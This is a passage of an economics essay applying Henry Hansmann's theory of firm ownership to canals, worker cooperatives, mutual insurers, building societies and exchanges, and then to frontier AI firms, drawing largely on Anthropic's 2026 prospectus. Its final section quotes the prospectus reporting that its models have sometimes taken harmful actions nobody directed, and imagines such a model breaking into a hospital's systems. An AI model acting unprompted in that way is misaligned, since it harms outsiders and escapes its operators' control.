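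Hansmann and Mariana Pargendler's *The Evolution of Shareholder Voting Rights* (2014) gives an economic explanation, based on company charters and historians' work on who bought the shares. Many early companies ran a canal, bridge, turnpike or bank with little local competition, and their shareholders were often the merchants, farmers and landowners who used it. Turnpikes were usually poor investments, but a better road made a farm more valuable. Such a company was close to a consumer cooperative, and its members mainly feared that one of them would take it over and exploit the rest.

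Suppose 20 competing merchants own a canal with 200 shares, and each sends 100 boatloads a year along it. One merchant buys 101 shares and raises the toll by $4. If traffic stays the same, the canal collects an extra $8,000 a year. The majority owner pays $400 of this and gets $4,040 back as a shareholder. A rival left with 5 shares also pays $400 but gets back only $200. The majority owner can then undercut the others or refuse to carry their goods. If no shareholder could cast more than 10 votes, the majority owner would have 10 votes against the others' 99.

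### Customers, small investors or democrats?

The canal's voting limit would also have protected investors who never shipped anything. A majority shareholder can take money from other investors by paying himself a large salary or lending himself the company's funds. *Shareholder voting rights in early American corporations* (Hilt, 2013) finds this explanation consistent with data on companies created in New York up to 1825. The canal example therefore fits both accounts, as well as a democratic idea of the company. Choosing among them requires cases where they predict different things.

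Differences between industries are the most useful evidence. Manufacturers mostly had one vote per share from early on. New York's 1811 law on manufacturing companies required it, while the state was still limiting large shareholders' votes in other industries. If Americans had adopted such limits because they thought all companies should be democratic, the limits should have been about as common in cotton mills as in canals. Hansmann and Pargendler can easily explain the difference, because a mill's shareholders did not depend on it for cloth.

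Investor protection is a harder way to explain the pattern, since a dishonest majority can rob the minority in a cotton mill too. Its defenders could reply that early manufacturers often had few shareholders, who knew each other and could look after themselves. Pargendler and Hansmann (2013), in *A New View of Shareholder Voting in the Nineteenth Century*, look for further evidence in England and France, and argue that investor protection fails to explain why the limits varied between industries and ownership structures, or why companies eventually dropped them.

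Evidence from share prices supports the opposite view. In a working paper on early New York companies, Hilt describes insiders with sweeping power to use a company's resources for themselves. He finds that publicly traded companies with limits on large holders were worth more than those without. One would expect this if the limits stopped insiders from stealing. If the limits had mainly kept prices low for customers, the shares should have been worth less to an outside investor. The finding isn't decisive, because it is a correlation and because a share in an early bank could also help its holder get a loan, in which case the share price would include some of the benefit of being a customer.

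Dunlavy's theory does not easily explain why American companies moved to one share, one vote earlier than European ones, during the same decades in which American states were giving the vote to nearly all white men. People may have come to think of companies and states as different kinds of thing, but the theory would then need to explain why. Hansmann and Pargendler suggest that as governments took over roads and began to regulate prices, customers had less need to own their suppliers, and shares passed to people who wanted only a return.

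Dunlavy's account better explains the law's default rules. Britain's Companies Act of 1862 included model rules for companies of every kind. These gave shareholders one vote for each of their first 10 shares, one for every 5 additional shares up to 100, and one for every 10 after that, so a holder of 1,000 shares had 118 votes. Companies could adopt a different rule, but because the default covered factories as well as canals, it seems to reflect a general idea of fairness more than an effort to protect customers.

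Wright questions the democratic label, arguing that early American companies were mostly well-governed republics, with many checks on self-dealing besides the vote. If so, a limit on large shareholders' votes may have been one safeguard among several, and companies could have dropped it when other safeguards improved.

The customer account best explains where the limits appeared, while investor protection may explain why they remained attractive in companies with many outside shareholders. Hansmann's theory holds up fairly well. He and Pargendler devised their explanation after the events, but it implies that certain industries should have had the limits and others should not, which could have proved wrong.

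### Law firms after the ban on outside owners

Law firms support the theory less than they first appear to, because most American states forbid people who are not lawyers from owning them. This makes it hard to tell whether costs explain who owns them. Places that have dropped the ban provide a better test. New South Wales let law firms become companies in 2001, and Slater & Gordon, an Australian firm known for personal injury claims, listed its shares in 2007. England and Wales began licensing firms with outside owners in 2012.

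Outside investors have mostly gone into high-volume work such as injury claims, where a firm needs money for advertising and for cases that may take years to pay. The largest London commercial firms have stayed partnerships. This is broadly what Hansmann would expect, because a claims business needs more capital and its workers have less in common, with a few senior lawyers directing many junior staff on routine work.

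But partners' interests may not need to be as similar as Hansmann suggests. Many large firms have stopped dividing profits by seniority and now pay their most successful partners several times as much as others. These firms have had arguments and defections, but few have sold to investors. Another explanation for partner ownership is that a commercial law firm's main assets are its lawyers' skills and client relationships, so an investor who bought the firm could lose most of its value if the partners left. A partnership is also only partly an example of worker ownership, since junior lawyers, secretaries and IT staff usually have no vote.

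### The plywood cooperatives

The plywood mills of the American Northwest are a better test of whether ordinary workers can own a factory. Workers opened the first, Olympia Veneer, in Washington State in 1921, and more than twenty others followed. Members typically bought one share each, had one vote and received the same hourly pay. They often rotated between jobs and usually hired a manager who wasn't a member.

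The economists Ben Craig and John Pencavel compared these mills with ordinary ones making the same product in the same region. In *The Behavior of Worker Cooperatives* (1992), they found that when the price of plywood changed, ordinary mills mainly changed how many people they employed, while cooperatives mainly changed pay. Suppose a mill has 100 workers on $20 an hour and needs to cut its wage bill by a fifth. An ordinary mill might dismiss 20 of them, while a cooperative would keep all 100 and pay them $16 an hour. In *Participation and Productivity* (1995), they estimated that the cooperatives produced between 6 and 14 per cent more than ordinary mills would have with the same inputs. The comparison involves few cooperatives, and particularly hard-working people may have chosen to join them, but it shows no sign that voting made the mills inefficient.

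Hansmann explains the mills by their members' similar interests. Most members did semi-skilled work, and the manager, whose job differed most, had no vote. Members who were paid equally also had little to argue about when dividing the surplus.

This probably helps explain how the cooperatives lasted for decades, but it is less useful for explaining why they formed. Investors owned many plywood mills with the same kinds of workers and jobs, and other industries had equally similar workforces without producing cooperatives. Local imitation may have mattered more, since workers could see a successful cooperative in the next town and copy its rules. The members also created some of the similarity themselves by choosing equal pay and job rotation, so one can't treat these as causes of worker ownership.

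Profitable mills had a different problem, because a share could cost tens of thousands of dollars, which young workers struggled to pay. Retiring members then had a reason to sell the whole mill to a company, and existing members had a reason to hire staff without making them members. Olympia Veneer did both, selling itself to United States Plywood in the 1950s. Most of the remaining cooperatives closed later in the century, as timber became scarcer and cheaper boards replaced plywood. Ordinary mills in the region were closing too, so the closures don't show that worker ownership had failed.

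Evidence from Uruguay also suggests that cooperatives are rare for reasons other than failure. Gabriel Burdín (2014), in *Are Worker-Managed Firms More Likely to Fail Than Conventional Enterprises?*, found that worker-managed firms there were 29 per cent less likely than conventional ones to close in a given period, after adjusting for other differences. If competition were steadily eliminating worker ownership because of its costs, one would expect these firms to close more often. The obstacle may instead be raising the money to start one. The result could also mean that only unusually promising cooperatives get started.

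### Do mutuals take fewer risks?

Customer-owned insurers and savings institutions, known as mutuals, allow a more direct test of part of the theory. If shareholders are tempted to gamble with customers' money, as Hansmann argues, mutuals should take fewer risks than shareholder-owned firms.

Joan Lamm-Tennant and Laura Starks tested this in *Stock versus Mutual Ownership Structures* (1993), using data on American property and liability insurers from 1980 to 1987. They measured risk by how much an insurer's loss ratio, its claims divided by its premiums, varied over time. Shareholder-owned insurers had more variable ratios than mutuals and did relatively more of their business in riskier types of insurance and riskier states.

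This has at least two other possible explanations. First, a mutual cannot easily sell shares after a bad year, so it has to be careful even if its managers care nothing about policyholders. Second, some kinds of insurance require managers to use a lot of judgment, and shareholders may be better than scattered policyholders at supervising them. In that case, the type of business would determine who owned the insurer, and ownership might not affect risk.

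Many American savings and loan associations, which took deposits and made home loans, changed their form of ownership, so the same lender can be compared under both. In *Organizational form and risk taking in the savings and loan industry*, Benjamin Esty (1997) examined their record in the 1980s, when hundreds failed. Shareholder-owned associations had more variable profits than mutuals, which were owned by their members. Mutuals that converted to shareholder ownership tended to move into riskier assets, and their profits became more variable.

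The conversions Esty studied are better evidence than a comparison of different firms, because each association can be compared with itself before the change. But managers may convert a mutual because they already plan to expand into riskier business and need capital for it. The setting was also extreme. The government insured deposits, so depositors had little reason to leave a reckless association, and many associations were already close to insolvency, leaving shareholders very little to lose.

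Heiko Hesse and Martin Čihák's *Cooperative Banks and Financial Stability* (2007), which examined more than 16,000 banks in 29 countries, suggests that the pattern extends beyond that crisis. Cooperative banks were less profitable than commercial banks, but their returns were so much steadier that they were further from insolvency by the paper's measure. Their returns might be steadier because they lend to safer customers, but that could be a result of who owns them.

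Mutual ownership doesn't prevent all dangerous promises. Equitable Life, a British mutual insurer, had guaranteed some policyholders a minimum rate when they turned their savings into a pension. As interest rates fell, the guarantees became expensive, and the managers tried to offset the cost by paying those policyholders smaller bonuses. In 2000, Britain's highest court ruled against this, which cost the insurer about £1.5 billion. It had no shareholders to absorb the loss, so the loss fell on the other policyholders. Equitable Life stopped taking new customers that December.

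The theory has a more mixed record of predicting when financial firms become mutuals. If regulation makes it safer to buy insurance from a shareholder-owned company, mutual ownership should become less common. But Metropolitan Life became a mutual in 1915, after New York had tightened its insurance laws in 1906 following a scandal, and it returned to shareholder ownership only in 2000. Perhaps policyholders still distrusted shareholders, or managers wanted to stop financiers from buying control. Hansmann's formula is consistent with either reason, but no one could have used it in 1906 to predict the conversion.

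### Building societies and the temptation of a payout

Until 1986, British law did not let building societies become shareholder-owned companies. Abbey National was the first to convert, in 1989. Halifax, Woolwich, Alliance & Leicester and Northern Rock followed in 1997, and Bradford & Bingley in 2000.

Managers said they needed capital to expand beyond mortgages and compete with banks, which were moving into mortgages. Hansmann's theory fits this well. Regulators and deposit insurance had long protected depositors, so they gained less from owning the society than they once had, while doing without shareholders' money was becoming a greater disadvantage.

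But members also had a reason to vote for conversion that had nothing to do with how well a society was run. Suppose a society has a million members and £1 billion in reserves from earlier profits. Membership gives an average saver better interest, worth £10 a year. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, £10 a year forever is worth £200 today. If conversion pays each member £1,000 in shares, members will vote for it even if the new bank is less efficient than the society. Most of the £1,000 comes from profits that earlier members left behind and that would otherwise have benefited future members.

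Conversion votes are therefore weak evidence that investor ownership had become cheaper overall. Shelagh Heffernan (2005), in *The effect of UK building society conversion on pricing behaviour*, found that converted societies tended to offer customers less favourable rates. None of the converted societies is still an independent bank. Competitors bought several, and the government rescued Northern Rock and Bradford & Bingley in 2008. These rescues are consistent with the research on risk-taking, but the financial crisis also ruined many banks that had never been mutuals.

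The way the wave ended also suggests that the payout mattered. In 1997 Nationwide, the largest remaining society, began requiring new members to sign over any future payout to charity, and the following year its members narrowly rejected conversion. No society has converted by listing its shares since 2000, although societies still face competition and need capital.

### Stock exchanges and card networks

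Stock exchanges are a clearer success for the theory. Hart and Moore published their model of exchanges in 1996, when brokers still owned most of the big ones. Stockholm's exchange had already converted to shareholder ownership in 1993, but the major conversions came later, including Australia's in 1998, London's in 2000 and New York's in 2006.

Competition between exchanges grew and their members' interests diverged. In the model, these are the two conditions that favour an outside owner. Electronic trading let investors move orders between exchanges easily, and it divided the members. Brokers who earned their living on the trading floor wanted to keep it open, while global banks wanted fast, cheap trading on screens. Exchanges also needed money for computer systems and for buying competitors.

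The prospect of a payout may have contributed here too. A member of the New York Stock Exchange received $300,000 in cash and 80,177 shares, which were worth more than $5 million when trading began. At the start of 2005, a membership had sold for less than $1 million. Unlike a building society's customers, though, members had paid a market price for their memberships, so they were mostly cashing in something they had bought.

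Later events also support Hansmann. Brokers who no longer owned the exchanges complained about the exchanges' fees, especially for market data. In 2019, nine financial firms, including Morgan Stanley, Fidelity and Citadel Securities, announced a new exchange that they would own, and it opened the next year. Customers who thought they were overpaying an investor-owned exchange had gone back to owning one, but as a small group of large firms, without open membership.

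Visa and Mastercard's conversion from bank-owned networks to listed companies is harder to count as a successful prediction of the theory. Thousands of banks owned the two networks, and the networks set the interchange fee that a shop's bank pays to the customer's bank on each purchase. Shops sued, arguing that competing banks were using the networks to fix prices. Mastercard listed its shares in 2006 and Visa in 2008. Mastercard told investors that a more independent board and public shareholders would help it deal with legal and regulatory challenges.

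Hansmann can count legal exposure as a cost of bank ownership. But his theory gave no particular reason to expect that competition law would end that ownership, so the case is consistent with the theory but doesn't test it. Like farmers who own a dairy, the banks had protected only their own interests, and the shops on the other side of the deal went to court.

Even after listing, Mastercard barred any single holder from owning more than 15 per cent of its voting stock. The rule made it hard for one bank to gain control of a network its competitors depended on. Hansmann and Pargendler think canal companies had a similar aim two centuries earlier.

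### Where equal votes have lasted

One member, one vote has lasted longest in organisations whose members have modest stakes and want roughly the same thing. American federal credit unions have given each member one vote since 1934, regardless of how much they have saved. They lend mostly to households and can grow from retained profits. They also have a tax exemption, so their survival doesn't prove that they would beat banks on equal terms.

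Organizations usually abandoned equal votes when members' stakes became very unequal. Investors in canals and banks moved to one vote per share, and Visa's member banks voted largely according to their volume of business. The building societies and exchanges also moved away from equal votes because they needed outside capital. But a cooperative whose members have fairly similar interests can still disappear if current members can sell what their predecessors built, so the rules about reserves matter nearly as much as the voting rule.

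Equal voting may also last because members vote on very little. Nationwide, a mutual whose members elect its board, bought the bank Virgin Money for £2.9 billion in 2024 without asking them to approve the purchase. A large shareholder-owned company might have needed its shareholders' approval for a comparable acquisition. A mutual that leaves such decisions to its managers avoids many of the disputes that Hansmann thinks make member ownership inefficient, but its members also have less control than "one member, one vote" suggests.

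When control is worth a lot, a rule of one vote per person also depends on knowing who really owns the shares. In the 1760s, anyone with £500 of stock in Britain's East India Company had one vote, and more stock brought no more votes. Robert Clive, who had made a fortune in India and wanted allies on the board, put £100,000 into stock and divided it among friends to create 200 votes. His opponents did the same, and he lost the election. Parliament responded in 1767 by making new holders wait six months before they could vote.

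## Which group the theory expects to control a frontier AI firm

Frontier AI firms are a useful test of Hansmann's theory because he developed it long before they existed, so he cannot have shaped it to fit them. The test is imperfect because anyone who estimates the costs today already knows who controls these companies.

The closest published application may be *Governance and Technological Challenge in Digital Solidarity Economies* (2025), which uses Hansmann's trade-off to study a transport platform in South Korea. The ratings and predictions below are new inferences from his criteria, and no published study supports them.

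In the simplest version of Hansmann's formula, the cheapest owner is the group whose cost of contracting exceeds its cost of ownership by the most. Nobody has measured these costs for an AI firm, so each is rated here as low, medium or high.

Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which published a prospectus in October 2026 and listed its shares in November. OpenAI has published much less. Google and Meta can pay for AI research out of advertising profits, so the ratings apply best to independent firms.

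### Financial investors

Independent AI firms raise sums that their staff and customers could not easily supply. Outlook Business reported that OpenAI had completed a $122 billion funding round by April 2026, to which Amazon promised $50 billion and Nvidia and SoftBank promised $30 billion each. Anthropic's listing and a concurrent private share sale raised $107.3 billion, about $2 billion of which went to its founders.

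Most of this money is for computing. Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, about half due by the end of 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. (Press reports before the listing gave totals of $518 billion and $807 billion because they relied on earlier documents or counted different contracts.) Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that the five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver. That is about one and a half times Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

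Lenders could in theory provide the money without taking ownership, but they prefer assets they can seize, and an AI firm rents much of its computing and spends heavily on research. Less than a third of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026 went on serving customers. Most of the rest paid for training, research and running Claude internally. A bank would struggle to judge whether that research was worth doing, or to sell the results if the firm failed. Models also go out of date quickly. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old.

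Fixed computing bills make the firm riskier still. Suppose a firm owes $100 billion a year for computing, regardless of sales, and expects revenue of $130 billion. If revenue is 30 per cent lower, at $91 billion, the firm is $9 billion short before it has paid any salaries. Thousands of investors with other holdings could bear that loss between them, but 5,300 employees who owned the firm would lose $1.7 million each.

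Some evidence points the other way. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, which implies that it had used only about $9 billion of outside money in five years. Anthropic has also been able to borrow, issuing bonds rated one notch below investment grade. But the reserves probably matter mainly as a guarantee, because a supplier would be reluctant to build data centres for a customer that could not survive a bad year. Investors' cost of contracting is high as long as the firm needs such a guarantee. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and created a for-profit arm in 2019 because it needed more money than a nonprofit could raise.

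Investors' cost of ownership is low because their interests are similar. Most investors know little about training language models, but investors also own aircraft engine makers without knowing much about designing engines. This assessment applies only to investors who have no other business with the firm, which excludes some of the largest.

### Chip and cloud suppliers

A company that builds a data centre for one customer risks losing most of its investment if the customer stops paying, so suppliers protect themselves by contract. In September 2026, CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reported that Anthropic was committed to about 80 per cent of its planned infrastructure spending, because it either could not cancel or had to pay regardless of use. If Anthropic spends less with Google than it promised, it has to pay the difference.

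Such promises are worth little if the customer goes bankrupt. But computing is scarce, so a supplier could rent many of the same chips to somebody else. That may be why xAI let Anthropic cancel, with 90 days' notice, most of a deal worth up to $84.5 billion. Suppliers' cost of contracting is therefore medium.

Suppliers of computing and chips have a high cost of ownership as a group. Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete to rent out computing, while Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom compete over chips. If they owned an AI firm together, each would want the firm to buy from it rather than from its rivals. Ownership would also add to a risk they already bear, since a fall in demand for AI would reduce both the value of their shares in the firm and their sales to it.

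The big cloud companies are the hardest case for Hansmann's categories because they belong to several groups at once. Anthropic's prospectus describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as its investors, customers, suppliers, distributors and competitors. Amazon owns 14.7 per cent of its stock and Google 13.7 per cent, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. In 2025, 47 per cent of Anthropic's sales went through Amazon and Google, which kept about 16 cents of every dollar, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). They also see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms.

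A large shareholding gives a supplier only a small incentive to treat the firm well. If Google charged Anthropic an extra $1 billion for computing, it would gain $1 billion as a supplier and lose about $137 million as a shareholder, for a net gain of about $863 million. The gain would disappear only if Google owned all the shares. With 51 per cent, it would still gain $490 million and would also have the votes to make Anthropic accept the price.

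The same holds for a cloud company's interests as a competitor. Suppose a decision would cost Anthropic $1 billion and bring $200 million to Google's own AI business. With its present stake, Google would lose $137 million on its shares and gain $63 million overall, even though the two companies together would lose $800 million. If Google owned all of Anthropic, it would refuse because it would bear the full $1 billion loss.

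So by Hansmann's reasoning, a cloud company should either own an AI firm completely or have very little control over it. Full ownership also has drawbacks. If Google owned Anthropic, Amazon would have less reason to sell Claude to its customers, and Anthropic could no longer make its suppliers compete for its business. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. The theory therefore implies that an AI firm should take the cloud companies' money without giving them many votes, and Anthropic has issued them shares with no general voting rights.

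### Researchers and other staff

Good AI researchers are scarce and can change employers easily. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* describes figures published in May 2025 by SignalFire, a venture capital firm. Of the staff Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023, 80 per cent were still there two years later. The share was 78 per cent at Google DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta. Only three of the 14 researchers named on the paper that introduced Meta's Llama model still worked at Meta. These figures predate some of the largest pay offers.

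Staff who can easily change employers can demand high pay. Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on staff in one recent quarter, about $1.1 billion of it in stock, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. That is more than $100,000 per person per month for about 5,300 employees. Staff can also influence decisions by threatening to leave, as most of OpenAI's did in 2023 after its board dismissed Sam Altman.

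Staff therefore have a low cost of contracting, with two qualifications. Those who leave early usually forfeit unvested shares, which ties them to a firm more closely than their skills would. And a researcher who thinks a model is dangerous can resign over its release but can't prevent it. If many staff care about preventing such releases, a high salary does not fully protect them.

Like law firms, frontier AI firms depend on a fairly small number of skilled people. Anthropic's revenue per employee was $6.6 million over the past year. But law firms need little capital, while Anthropic's computing commitments come to about $170 million per employee.

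Employees would also disagree about how to divide the profits. Anthropic's seven founders together own about 10 per cent of the company, worth roughly $150 billion at the listing price, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. That averages over $21 billion each, and few other employees have close to that much. Kremer's model predicts that a majority of less productive workers would vote to redistribute. At Anthropic, length of service could divide employees as much as ability. The company had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 by the end of September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, so more than four-fifths had worked there for less than two years. With one vote each, these newer employees could outvote everyone who joined when the company was small and its shares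 were risky.

Employees would probably also disagree about safety, military contracts and how quickly to release models, because staff in sales, research and security see different parts of these questions and have different things to lose. These differences make the cost of ownership high for employees.

Employees can influence a firm's decisions without owning it. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* points out that technology companies commonly give staff shares but no formal say in decisions, and suggests worker-run committees at OpenAI and Anthropic. This is consistent with Hansmann's theory. A safety committee would let researchers raise the one concern that pay doesn't address, without having to agree on pay or to finance a data centre.

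### Business customers

By the end of September 2026, more than 11,900 customers had each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over the previous year, and about 250 had each brought at least $10 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. A firm could treat such customers worse if they found it hard to switch to another provider.

Much of the evidence suggests they can. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that open models, which anyone can download, are about four months behind the best closed ones, according to Yeni Şafak. The price of processing text with AI fell by 97 per cent from the end of 2024. No company has kept the lead for long. At Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models handled more than half of text traffic in August 2026, up from 13 per cent in April. Meta, one of Anthropic's largest customers, has been trying to use Claude less,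 according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026).

But Anthropic took nearly two-thirds of the spending on Vercel's platform, so the customers who pay most may be the least willing to leave. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues that leads on benchmarks fade within a year or so but that switching costs last. In a poll of 500 American executives, 47 per cent said their company would stop functioning properly if its main AI supplier cut off service the next day, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*. Zapier, which ran the poll, sells automation software. The question also measures how badly a company would cope with a sudden shutdown, which is weak evidence of whether it could change supplier over six months.

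The cost of switching limits how much a supplier can overcharge. Suppose a bank spends $10 million a year on one firm's models, would have to spend $3 million to move to a rival, and plans three years ahead. The firm can overcharge the bank by up to $1 million a year before the bank would save money by leaving. If the bank already uses two suppliers and could move its work for $300,000, the limit falls to $100,000 a year. Keeping a second supplier is much cheaper than buying a share of an AI firm, so the cost of contracting is medium at most.

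Customers would find it hard to own the firm together because they come from every industry, and some compete with each other or with the firm. The five largest brought in about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so they would have great power if votes followed spending and almost none if each customer had one vote. It is also unclear who the members would be, because nearly half of sales go through cloud companies that bill the customers directly. A smaller group, such as a few large banks, might manage to own an AI firm jointly, as brokers and fund managers did with their new stock exchange.

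### Individual users

ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and OpenAI assumes in its advertising forecasts that its products will have 2.75 billion weekly users by 2030. Most individual users pay nothing or a monthly fee that they can cancel. Individual users are also a fairly small source of income for some firms. Anthropic earned $789 million from subscriptions in 2025, about 17 per cent of its revenue.

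Users are more at risk from poor quality that they can't detect. Someone who asks a chatbot about a mortgage or a rash may not know enough to notice a bad answer. OpenAI has been testing advertisements, and if a firm let advertisers influence its answers, users might never find out. This resembles the problem with nursing homes, so the cost of contracting is medium even though the service is cheap.

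A frontier AI firm owned by its users would be extremely hard to govern. Suppose it had 500 million users and bad management cost them $5 billion a year. Each would lose $10, too little to justify an evening spent reading the accounts. Very few would vote carefully, so a small organised group could dominate elections. Many users would also rather not give the firm their passport to prove their identity.

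Hansmann expects nonprofits to form for patrons who cannot easily judge quality and cannot organise. The argument for a nonprofit is therefore stronger for chatbots than for software that companies buy and test themselves. However, a frontier AI firm needs capital most, and a pure nonprofit cannot raise it by selling shares.

### People whose work trains the models

AI firms train their models on books, articles, code and conversations, mostly written by people who never agreed to supply them. Publishers who license their archives are patrons in the ordinary sense. A novelist whose book a firm copied without asking is harder to classify, because she supplied something valuable but never transacted with the firm.

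A writer's cost of contracting is high. She may not know that a firm used her book, and could hardly work out what it added to the model. Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books, which BestHub's *Anthropic Files Confidential IPO Prospectus, Targeting a Trillion‑Dollar Valuation* calls the largest copyright settlement in American history, but most people who write online have never received anything. AI firms have a similar problem. Anthropic estimates that between 5 and 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service. According to Mint, these probably include rival labs training their own models on Claude's answers.

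Owning the firm would be a poor remedy for the people whose writing went into its models. There may be a billion of them, and if they shared $1.5 billion equally, each would get $1.50. Before dividing the money, they would have to agree on whether a novel counts for more than ten thousand forum posts. Professional writers could more easily own an organisation that bargains for them, much as farmers own marketing cooperatives. American songwriters and music publishers have done this for over a century through ASCAP, which collects their performance royalties.

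### The ratings together

| Group | Cost of contracting | Cost of ownership | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial investors | High | Low | Huge fixed commitments and little collateral; similar interests and spread risks |
| Chip and cloud suppliers | Medium | High | Non-cancellable contracts that fail if the firm does; rivals of each other and sometimes of the firm |
| Researchers and other staff | Low | High | Scarce skills and high pay; unequal stakes, different views and little capital |
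| Business customers | Medium | High | Several suppliers but some lock-in; many industries and very different spending |
| Individual users | Medium | High | Cheap service of uncertain quality; hundreds of millions of people with tiny stakes |
| People whose work trains the models | High | High | Often no agreement at all; contributions that nobody can measure |

Investors are the only group with a high cost of contracting and a low cost of ownership, so the theory predicts fairly clearly that they would control the firm. Moving any single rating by one step would not change this prediction.

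The people whose work trains the models would probably rank behind groups that appear to score worse. They look like the next-best owners because their two costs are both rated "high", but that rating covers a wide range. Organising a billion people would probably cost much more than they lose through unfair treatment.

### What would change the answer

The prediction could change because investors' advantage comes mainly from the firm's need for capital. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic kept about 66 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026 after the cost of serving customers, partner fees and marketing. If computing became much cheaper, or if sales grew much faster than the cost of research, a firm could pay for its own expansion and would need investors less. That has not happened yet. Anthropic made an operating profit of nearly $1 billion in the second quarter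 but an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

If a single firm dominated the market, customers would have much more reason to own it. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) considers it unlikely that one firm will take the whole market. However, thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company plans to have its models improve their successors, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. If one firm got far enough ahead this way, its customers might have no alternative supplier.

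Customers who owned the dominant firm would have no reason to overcharge themselves, but Abrardi, Colombo and Mori warn that customers usually differ from each other more than investors do. The theory would expect customers to control the firm only if buying from it under contract caused enough waste, such as projects they abandon because of the price or backup systems they build in case the firm cuts them off.

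Governments would have similar reasons to become joint owners, since they would depend on the same supplier for defence, health care and tax collection. A government that can regulate the firm's prices and forbid it to cut off the service may not need to own it. Foreign governments have less power to regulate the firm, so they would gain more from a share of the votes. According to a software executive quoted by ITPro, Anthropic had to switch off its top models for everybody in summer 2026 to comply with an order to block foreign nationals. Customers who owned the company could not have voted to ignore that order, but foreign governments that co-owned it might have insisted on data centres outside the country that issued the order.

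The theory predicts that staff will have high pay, large grants of shares and a lot of informal influence, but not a majority of the votes. Automation could change this. In September 2026, Claude wrote 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase. If models take over more research as well, employees will have less power to demand good terms, so their cost of contracting will rise. The few who remain may also be more alike, which would make them better owners. Automation could therefore strengthen the economic case for staff ownership but leave staff too weak to obtain it.

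Groups without votes will still affect what the firm does. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic will probably drift towards maximising profit despite their limits on shareholders, because nothing restrains the power of other stakeholders. A firm that needs its suppliers, staff and largest customers to stay has to please them whoever elects the board. Hansmann's theory explains who gets formal control, but formal control may have less influence on the firm's behaviour than one would expect.

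### Could AI make large memberships workable?

Several of the high ratings depend on the cost of collective decisions, which AI might reduce. In Herbst and his co-author's model of ownership, an investor-owned firm is usually the most efficient form when collective decisions are expensive. As that cost falls, nonprofits or cooperatives increasingly do better, depending on the cost of improving quality. If AI made it much easier for millions of people to decide things together, the same reasoning would favour large memberships.

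In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a language model to read people's opinions on political questions, write a statement the group might support and revise it after their criticism. They tested it on more than 5,000 people in Britain, in small groups. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and their views tended to move closer together.

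This is good evidence that AI can save time finding common ground. It is weaker evidence about running a company, because the participants had no money at stake. In the milk collection example, the small farms voted against the new system because they would have lost $500 each, and a well-written statement would not have changed that. Members who are dividing profits also have a reason to exaggerate their needs to the model, just as they would to a human mediator. AI may therefore do more to speed up decisions than to prevent bad ones.

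AI could help members supervise managers by reading the accounts and summarising what each proposal would mean for them. But in an AI firm, the managers might control the model that writes the summaries. Members would need a competitor's model, or independent checks on the firm's own.

Taking part in decisions can be worthwhile in itself. *the ownership of firms* notes that Hansmann lists three such benefits: people may enjoy it, workers may feel more in control, and it may train them for democracy. He thinks the evidence suggests these benefits are smaller than the costs. If AI lowered the costs enough, the benefits could outweigh them for a workforce of 5,300. That seems less likely for 500 million users, because each would still have almost no influence on the result.

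### People who have no dealings with the firm

The main limit of applying Hansmann's theory here is that it leaves out people who neither trade with an AI firm nor supply it with anything, so the table has no row for them. Anthropic says in the first risk listed in its prospectus that its models have sometimes taken "harmful actions that no user or third party directed". If such a model broke into a hospital's computers, the patients might never have used any of the company's products, and their losses would not count in determining which group could own the firm at the lowest cost.

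Some harms to outsiders are modest enough for other remedies. Data centres need grid connections and power stations, and households may end up paying part of the cost. In June 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered six American grid operators to explain or reform their rules on connecting large users, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Anthropic has promised to pay for all grid upgrades needed for its own data centres, but is still working out what to do about capacity it leases. Regulation and company commitments of this kind may be enough to deal with the effect on electricity bills.

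They may not be enough for a catastrophe, and none of the groups that would be good owners has much reason to give outsiders' safety the weight it deserves. Investors would bear little of the harm. Staff may know the most about the danger and care about preventing it. But the options Anthropic had granted were worth about $98 billion at the end of June 2026, so a long delay could cost many employees a great deal of money. Business customers generally want cheap, capable models as soon as possible.

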